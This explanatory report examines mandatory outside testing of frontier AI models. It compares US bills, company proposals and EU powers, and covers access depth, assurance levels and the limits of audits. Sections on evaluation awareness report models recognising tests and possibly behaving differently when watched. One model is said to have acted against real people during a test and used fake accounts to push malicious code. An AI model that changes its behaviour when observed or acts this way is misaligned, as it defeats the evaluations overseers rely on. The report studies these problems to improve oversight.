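# Objections to mandatory government access to AI models: false assurance and incumbent advantage

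## What mandated model access is and what current proposals require

Mandated model access is a legal duty on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to let government or outside testers examine a model, its records or its staff. Legislators usually define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Supporters argue that a developer testing its own product has a financial interest in the result, and that outsiders who see only the finished product cannot check the developer's account of it. When Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and two colleagues released the outline of a federal bill, she said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (press release, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety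 Legislation*, 2026).

Critics make two main charges against laws of this kind. One is false assurance, meaning more confidence in a model's safety than the test evidence supports. Testers have limited time and access, so a clean report may mean only that they missed the problem. But once a statute requires the test, customers and courts may treat the report as certifying that the model is safe, and the public could end up less careful than if nobody had tested it.

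The other objection is incumbent advantage, meaning that established companies gain from a rule that costs their smaller rivals proportionally more. A startup that has just crossed the legal threshold has to pay for much the same work as a company with billions in revenue, which can afford to host auditors all year. Critics add that some of the largest developers have drafted their own mandates, and see this as a sign that those developers expect to benefit.

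Both objections have to be judged law by law, because "mandatory testing" covers very different requirements. Under one bill now in Congress, a federal department could demand a copy of the model. Under another, a private auditor might read company documents on the company's premises, with limits on note-taking.

### What a tester can receive

With query access, the most limited kind a developer can offer, the tester sends prompts through an interface, much as a customer would, and reads the answers. This shows how the product, with its filters on, responds to the questions the tester thought to ask. A developer can also supply a version with the safeguards weakened or switched off, which shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, considers such a version hazardous in itself, and its Advanced AI Framework proposes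 that any outsider who holds one be required to protect it in proportion to the damage it could do.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A tester who has them can run the model without the developer watching. The tester can also retrain it slightly to find out how easily its refusals can be removed, or inspect its internal activity while it answers. But sharing the weights makes them less secure, because anyone who copies them has the model, and each new holder is another target for thieves and foreign intelligence services.

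Training records and internal documents provide different information, such as what data the developer used, what its own tests found, which incidents its staff logged, and whether a safety threshold changed shortly before a launch. Interviews with staff add what nobody wrote down. An engineer can explain why a test stopped early or who had the authority to delay a release, which prompting the model cannot reveal.

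A tester can examine a model through queries and its weights, while an auditor can examine a company through its records and staff. Both are called "evaluation," but a law can require either without the other.

### Who tests frontier models in the United States now

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which evaluates models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists pre-deployment evaluations with CAISI among the things frontier developers already do, along with voluntary commitments to the White House and work with Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI still lacks a statutory basis. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize funding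 for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Private evaluators such as the nonprofit METR also examine models and company risk reports by agreement with each developer.

A White House order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order assigned risk evaluation to the National Security Agency, whereas OpenAI wants civilians at CAISI to do it (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). The companies' commitments under the White House Accord, signed in September 2026, are also voluntary.

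When testing is voluntary, the developer decides which model and version to submit, how early, and with what access. A tester who is refused a document has no way to appeal, and one who hopes to be invited back has some reason not to complain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the June order, objects to taking AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." Supporters of a mandate want to remove the developer's power to refuse. Whether they would also get better evidence depends on the terms of the law.

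### How to read a proposal

Bills and programs can differ in what the developer must hand over, who receives it, and what happens after a bad result. News reports tend to focus on the testing itself, but current proposals differ most on the third point, which is also the easiest to get wrong from a summary.

Four US proposals show the range of current approaches. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, comes from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Its original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The other two are June 2026 policy papers from Anthropic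 and OpenAI. They contain no statutory language and leave open much that a bill has to settle, so a gap in their columns below matters less than a gap in a bill's column.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; duties grow with company size | Trained with more than 10^25 operations, from developers above a revenue or spending line | "The most capable frontier models"; no figure |
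| What the developer hands over | On request: code, training data, weights, interface engine, details of training and architecture | Unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, as reasonably necessary | Unredacted risk report and system cards, access to its most capable models, answers to questions | No list; enough for CAISI to judge capabilities and safeguards |
| Who receives it | Department of Energy | A private auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed verification organization, which reports to the Commerce Department | An independent evaluator; a government agency reviews the reports | CAISI, plus private auditors and certified assessors |
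| When | Developer must be taking part before it deploys; no time limit on testing | Assessment report at least every six months; no outside review required before release | Developer's risk report every six months, with regular outside review | Before release, within a legal deadline |
| After a bad result | Report to the developer, data for Congress; release stays lawful | Recommended corrections, published summary; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | Options include fines, a bar on further models and limits on deployed ones | Published findings and recommended mitigations; developer decides on release |
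| For refusing to take part | No deployment; at least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Civil penalties that rise with revenue; possible bar on further models | "Enforceable consequences," unspecified |

### What the developer must hand over

S. 2938 reaches furthest. The Secretary of Energy may request anything necessary to carry out the testing program, and the listed examples include the weights and training data. The Secretary could settle for querying the model or ask for items the bill doesn't name. The bill provides for classified testing but has no confidentiality clause. It also sets no security standard for the copies the department would hold, which is surprising given how valuable a copy of the weights is.

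Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the examiner mostly goes to the material. Auditors get access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information they reasonably need, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the removal of documents and require that review take place at its own offices. The bill is stricter with companies in its top size class. They must retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's risk management, and any security rules they impose on it must be "narrowly tailored." If the developer withholds something important, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report. If the developer refuses access outright, the IVO can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties and an injunction. The bill provides no faster way to settle a dispute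 over what is "reasonably necessary," and a lawsuit can outlast a model's commercial life.

The two bills also require different things to be examined. The Energy Department would test models to estimate how likely each is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The definition is very broad, covering weaponization by a foreign adversary and threats to critical infrastructure, but also a significant erosion of economic competition and healthy labor markets. Its "loss-of-control scenario" covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming," which, read literally, includes a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer. Testers would have to decide which of these harms and behaviors to look for.

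Examiners under the FRONTIER Act look mainly at the company. The annual auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with its own published safety framework, which explains how it finds and manages catastrophic risks. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework, the governance behind it and the actual safeguards are adequate. It may well test models to do so, since applicants for an IVO license must submit their benchmarks and methods, but the bill prescribes no particular test. The IVO's assessments also cover models that a developer uses only internally, and large developers must send the government a summary of catastrophic risks about every three months. The deployment ban in S. 2938 applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, although the duty to take part begins as early as the first steps toward a training run.

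Anthropic's proposal would let an evaluator see the unredacted versions of the developer's risk report and system cards (the documents that describe a model's tests and capabilities at release), use the most capable models and put questions to the company. It does not list access to weights or training data. The evaluator could not keep or disclose confidential information but could otherwise publish almost anything, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. OpenAI does not list what an evaluator should be given. It wants CAISI to have classified computing facilities able to run frontier evaluations, which suggests tests on government-controlled machines, but it leaves open whether the weights would move there.

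### Who receives it

Only S. 2938 and OpenAI's plan would make a government agency the main tester. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test models itself, with outside assessors "to the extent feasible." It would give each developer a formal report and use the results in advising Congress. The bill does not require the department to publish anything about a particular model, so the public might learn that a model had gone through the federal program but not what the testers found.

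Under the FRONTIER Act, the government learns about models mostly from reports written by others. The IVO sends each assessment to an Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can request the unredacted report and the material behind it, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy. CAISI has no named role. The developer chooses and pays its examiner, subject to licensing and conflict-of-interest rules. Critics of required audits attack this arrangement more than any other.

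Anthropic also starts with private evaluators, though it concedes that the supply of them is not yet mature and would ideally like a government agency able to do the same work. OpenAI starts with CAISI and builds private assessors around it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that marked up OpenAI's paper provision by provision, doubts that private assessors are worth waiting for. It argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover. That seems right given the number of companies, but less obviously so given the number of models and updates they release, and it assumes the agency can hire the people it needs.

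### What follows from a bad result

Under S. 2938, nobody may deploy a covered system without taking part in the program and supplying what the Secretary requests. The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no safety standard that models must meet before release, although some press accounts read it that way. The department tests the system, reports the risks to the developer and recommends ways to contain them, but the developer doesn't have to adopt the recommendations and could lawfully start selling the model the day after an alarming report. The sponsors left the safety standard to a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a plan that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

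The ban might be stricter in practice than intended, however, because the bill sets no deadline for the testing and does not define "participate." A Secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for materials and treat the developer as out of compliance until they arrived. A court might reject that reading, but the text does not rule it out. As written, the bill allows a developer to release a dangerous model if its paperwork is complete, yet it could also delay a harmless model over a missing file.

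The FRONTIER Act does contain a standard. Developers in the top size class should reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose an IVO finds that a company falls short:

- The IVO sends its report, with recommended corrections, to the company and the Under Secretary at once.
- Within 14 days the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
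- Within another seven days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of the original report the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes the redacted report.

If the opinion is that the company's answer is inadequate, the ordinary procedure largely ends there. The civil penalties in this part of the bill apply to a developer that denies access, misses a filing or makes a material misrepresentation, but not to one that openly declines to follow the advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," which could close this gap.

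Stronger measures apply only if an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, subject to time limits and court review. Defying such an order can bring penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison. In the wide range of cases where a model's risks outweigh its benefits but catastrophe is not imminent, the main sanction is publicity.

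No one outside the company has to approve a model before release. The developer must publish a transparency report before or at launch, covering its own risk assessments, their results and how far it used third parties. The IVO must report at least once every six months, so it might not cover a new model until the model has been on the market for some time. After the developer has decided to release a model, the IVO must report within seven days if it concludes that new capabilities have overturned an earlier favorable finding, and the Under Secretary can order a special assessment after a substantial change.

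Anthropic accepts in its framework that there should "be a way to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it lists options for doing so. An agency could act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. It could impose fines, ban the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limit models already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the framework, together with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail.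 The framework is more tentative than that description. One optional limit on the agency would forbid it to act on its own view of the risk, so government scientists whose tests found a danger could do nothing unless the developer or its evaluator had reached the same conclusion or one of the first three conditions was met. Another option would require the agency to go to court for every remedy.

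Unlike both bills, however, the framework makes a weak evaluation a ground for action, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. This partly answers the false-assurance objection, because a developer could not rely on a report from an examiner who had only two days with the model and no access beyond a login.

OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has the staff and skill to do it, but would not let CAISI approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore concludes that the requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. Congress could weaken the mandate by cutting CAISI's budget,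 without repealing it.

OpenAI's paper would also put pressure on companies by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have never undergone a recognized safety evaluation, though how the bar would treat badly evaluated systems is less clear. Companies would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor (a rule that shields a company from liability if it has met stated requirements). The Institute thinks liability is what would give the other duties consequences, but complains that the paper states it as a single principle with no workable standard.

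### When the duties begin and what happens to state law

Start dates matter because several of these proposals would preempt, or displace, state law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all deal with frontier AI safety, and OpenAI wants Congress to build on them and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that preemption takes effect quickly, while test methods and qualified assessors take years to develop, so the state rules could be gone before the federal ones work.

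The FRONTIER Act is open to the same objection. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers, including any requirement to give outsiders access to models, weights or training data. That bar has no delayed start, but the annual audits begin a year after enactment. The IVO assessments begin a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first organization with room for a client, and the department has 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it uses the full period, developers would owe their first IVO engagement about eighteen months after enactment at the earliest. The damage depends on whether the word "new" spares state laws already on the books. If it does, the gap is small, but if it does not, there could be a year or more with fewer outside checks than today.

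Anthropic would accept federal preemption of state law only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the functions Congress expressly takes over. Jacobs and her cosponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," which leaves states free to go further.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has a mandate, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can then require a provider to reduce the risk,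 restrict the model's availability or withdraw it, without first finding that a catastrophe is imminent. Fines run to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before release. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, which leaves open how far the Commission can inspect work inside a laboratory.

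### Where the US bills stand in December 2026

None of the US proposals is law. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when it was introduced in September 2025. The FRONTIER Act was part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, until its sponsors introduced it separately (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared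 Committee this Summer*).

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale writes that many called the November elections a "blue tidal wave" and advises AI companies to expect more congressional oversight next year. The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs released in outline on 19 November with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers, impose civil penalties and give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The consequences it sets out are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors were still taking comments on the legislative language when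 they published the outline.

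## Whether the tests can show that a model is safe

If testers ask a model to break into a simulated company network and it succeeds, they have shown that it has a dangerous ability. They learn much less if it fails. The model may lack the ability, but the testers may also have had too few days, tested a version with its filters switched on, or been less skilled at prompting than a determined attacker. A report of "no dangerous capability found" could result from any of these, which is the scientific basis of the false-assurance objection.

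Safety also depends on how a model tends to behave, especially whether it is misaligned, meaning it acts on aims its developer did not intend. A tester can observe a model in a few thousand situations but must infer how it will behave in situations nobody has tested.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as safe behavior. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that some regulations define fairness in terms an auditor can measure, whereas much safety research assumes that people will know unsafe behavior when they see it. Even measurable definitions can conflict. ProPublica journalists found that COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants. Its developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups,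 so the dispute was about which standard to apply. Weighing benefits against catastrophic risks, as the FRONTIER Act does, leaves even more to judgment.

### What each depth of access lets a tester detect

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how testers' access to a model limits what they can find. With "black-box" access, testers can only query the model. They can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures outside the usual test sets, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) and backdoors (hidden triggers for behavior the model does not otherwise show).

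Black-box testers also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. If a product refuses to help design a pathogen, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate program that screens its answers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without that program.

The results also depend on who wrote the questions. A developer that knows the questions in advance can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a warning that companies can design a product to pass its test.

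Casper and colleagues distinguish several deeper kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Attacks that use this information as a guide |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, searches for dormant abilities, evidence of what the model knows |
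| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | Nearly everything white-box access allows |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Flaws traced to data or methods; tests aimed at what the developer did not check |

White-box access improves attacks because the tester can calculate how a small change to an input would shift the output. A program can use those calculations to search for an input that makes the model fail, whereas a black-box tester mostly works by trial and error. A model that withstands this search has passed a harder test. If brief retraining brings out a dangerous skill, the model's earlier refusals were poor evidence that it lacked the skill.

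De facto white-box access lets a tester run and retrain a model on the developer's machines. The tester can do almost everything that a tester with a copy of the weights can do, without the security risk of handing the weights over. A bill that allows only access through a chat window or a full copy of the weights leaves out this more useful option.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Access has improved since, though unevenly. In Vadlamani and colleagues' table of typical arrangements, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access and regulators have grey- or white-box access. Academics, civil society groups and users still work only from outputs, and the developer's own staff have the most access.

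METR has examined AI companies more closely than most outsiders have. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, that assessed misalignment risks from the AI agents these companies use internally. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

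Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic could do this because the testing is voluntary.

Testing before release, even with deeper access, doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Users find new purposes for a model, companies connect it to other software, and the developer keeps adjusting it. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous auditing for this reason, but they concede that it has its own problems, including deciding which uses the audit should cover.

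### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes good behavior in a test harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. An investigator reviews transcripts of automated behavior tests using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5,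 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Readers can't work out from these figures how far to discount the results. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might act more carefully, which would make the results too favorable. It might also do something harmful because it believes the people involved are simulated, which could make the results look worse than its behavior in ordinary use.

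Even so, evaluators have reason to take bad behavior seriously. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during an AISI test. AISI researchers found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They recommend that evaluators count undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

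Good behavior in a test is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. If two expert organizations cannot agree on what an improved score means, a legislator reading a one-page summary is unlikely to work it out. Access matters here too, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and a tester who sees only its outputs would miss this. A tester with white-box access could at least look for it.

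### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the best public record of what a serious outside assessor can and cannot conclude. The most relevant review covers the August 2026 report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low." ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's previous rating was "very low."

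Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior, unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely." Anthropic supports the second claim with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. It says each line shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Together they can make a stronger case, but only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

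Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

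A headline reading "independent evaluator agrees risk is low" would have been accurate but left out most of what a regulator needs to know. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous, that is little evidence that the next one will be safe. Arguments from limited capability also need tests that models still fail, and these are running out in some areas. According to the commentary at ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart.

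For the October review, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their effort as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers could not have been sure of either in advance.

METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk while criticizing the evidence for them. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was low but warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in the tests Anthropic used. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It found that a staff survey Anthropic cited had too small a sample, and that Anthropic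 had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

METR accepted the developer's conclusion in each of these reviews, but it also found errors and gaps that Anthropic had missed, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report in response. It therefore seems too harsh to read the reviews as a sign that outside assessment changes little. They do support the narrower criticism that a mandate requiring only the assessor's conclusion would have left out the most useful part of the work.

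METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it said the August report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

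This is some evidence that access changes findings, although the October and November reviews dealt with different risks, so they aren't directly comparable. Even deep access left questions open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to put it together.

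### What a pass is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Nobody knows the true numbers. Suppose that 1,000 models are tested, 100 of them are dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Then 45 safe models fail and 855 pass. The number of dangerous models that pass depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models it flags.

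| Test sensitivity | Dangerous models flagged | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 865 | About 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 905 | About 5.5% |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 950 | 10% |

If a share *d* of models is dangerous, and the tests catch a share *s* of dangerous models (their sensitivity) and wrongly flag a share *f* of safe ones, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is *d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)].

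In the bottom row, the test flags dangerous models no more often than safe ones, so a pass carries no information. The risk stays at 10%, but the developer now has a certificate. In the middle row, a pass cuts the risk by a little under half, so about one in 18 models that pass is dangerous. That reduction is useful, but it is far from showing that a model is safe.

In the same example, finding a dangerous ability is more informative than failing to find one. At 50% sensitivity, the test flags 95 models, of which 50 are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 53%.

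A pass is also less reassuring when dangerous models are more common. If 30% of models were dangerous and the test still caught half of them, about 18% of the models that passed would be dangerous. The same test could therefore offer less reassurance about a more capable generation of models, even if it caught the same share of the dangerous ones.

A second test helps less when it misses the same dangerous models as the first. If two tests each catch half of the dangerous models, together they would catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same models. A law that requires several assessors but lets them all use similar methods through the same interface may therefore catch few more dangerous models than a law that requires only one.

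Sensitivity is hard to estimate because nobody knows for certain which frontier models are dangerous, so testers have no answer key to check their results against. One approach is to train models with deliberate faults and count how many the testers find. Anthropic draws on experience of this general kind in its risk report, but infers only that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model is "somewhat unlikely." Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Sensitivity can also decline over time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that help overseers catch an AI agent's misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

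Supporters of mandatory testing can accept these numbers and still want the test, because at 50% sensitivity it finds 50 dangerous models that might otherwise have reached the market without anyone outside the company noticing. They can add that sensitivity depends partly on how much access the law grants. If black-box testing catches half of the dangerous models, and a right to retrain the model and read internal records raises that to 90%, the number missed falls from 50 to 10. No one has measured an improvement of that size for frontier models, but Casper and colleagues' work on the techniques and METR's findings with deeper access both suggest that more access improves detection.

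This is a good answer to the claim that imperfect tests are worthless, but a weaker answer to the false assurance objection. Catching a dangerous model helps only if someone acts on the result, and under S. 2938 the developer could release the model anyway. The benefit could also shrink if a pass leads people to use a model more widely or less carefully. So the reply works best for a law under which the government gets deep access, acts on failures and says little about passes.

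### Levels of assurance

Labeling how much an audit could have found is one way to stop readers from overrating a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, so a dangerous model and a safe one could both receive an AAL-1 audit.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At most, they could conclude roughly that this version, as the company presented it, met stated criteria on the tests they ran. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

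AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risk across the company. Auditors could say whether internal evidence supports important claims, and whether the company's practices leave gaps that testing a single model would not reveal. They still could not rule out that the company had misled them. Brundage and colleagues want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach this level in the near term. METR's October review, which relied on one document, falls well short of it. The November assessment comes much closer, so best practice may have moved beyond AAL-1 since January, at least at one company.

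At AAL-3, auditors would take even less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. They could reach firm conclusions about the company as a whole, but might still miss a serious, well-organized deception. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues write that neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet, and they call for research and pilot projects to change that.

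A bill passed in the next year or two could therefore require AAL-1 or AAL-2, and any official statement that implied more would be false assurance. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software and users' behavior change. They propose that every finding include the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

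### Access clauses to look for in a bill

The words "independent testing" in a bill's summary say almost nothing about sensitivity. These provisions say more:

- **Depth.** The tester should be able to use a version with its safeguards off, retrain it and examine its internal activity, on the developer's machines if security requires. Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act guarantees this. The first leaves the depth of testing to the Energy Secretary, and under the second an auditor might have to argue that such access is "reasonably necessary."
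- **Internal evidence.** Look for a right to the developer's own test results, including unfavorable ones, and to the underlying transcripts as well as summaries. METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring changed because of examples that the public version left out.
- **Choice of tests.** Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming ones the company has selected. A bill should also let testers keep their questions secret beforehand, or the developer can prepare for them.
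- **Time and computing power.** A right of access that lasts two days, or does not cover the cost of running long tests, will mostly produce reports that found nothing. Few summaries mention this, so it is worth checking the text.
- **Coverage.** METR (2026) concluded in a June progress report that periodic assessment of a whole company looks much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments fit this advice better than a single test before launch. A bill should also say which changes to a model require a new test.
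- **Disclosure of limits.** Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the access and methods behind it. The published report should state both, along with anything the developer withheld.
- **Control over publication.** A developer has legitimate secrets, but a right to redact them is different from a right to veto the findings. In the November assessment Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. A statute should guarantee at least that much.

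## How required audits turn into compliance theater

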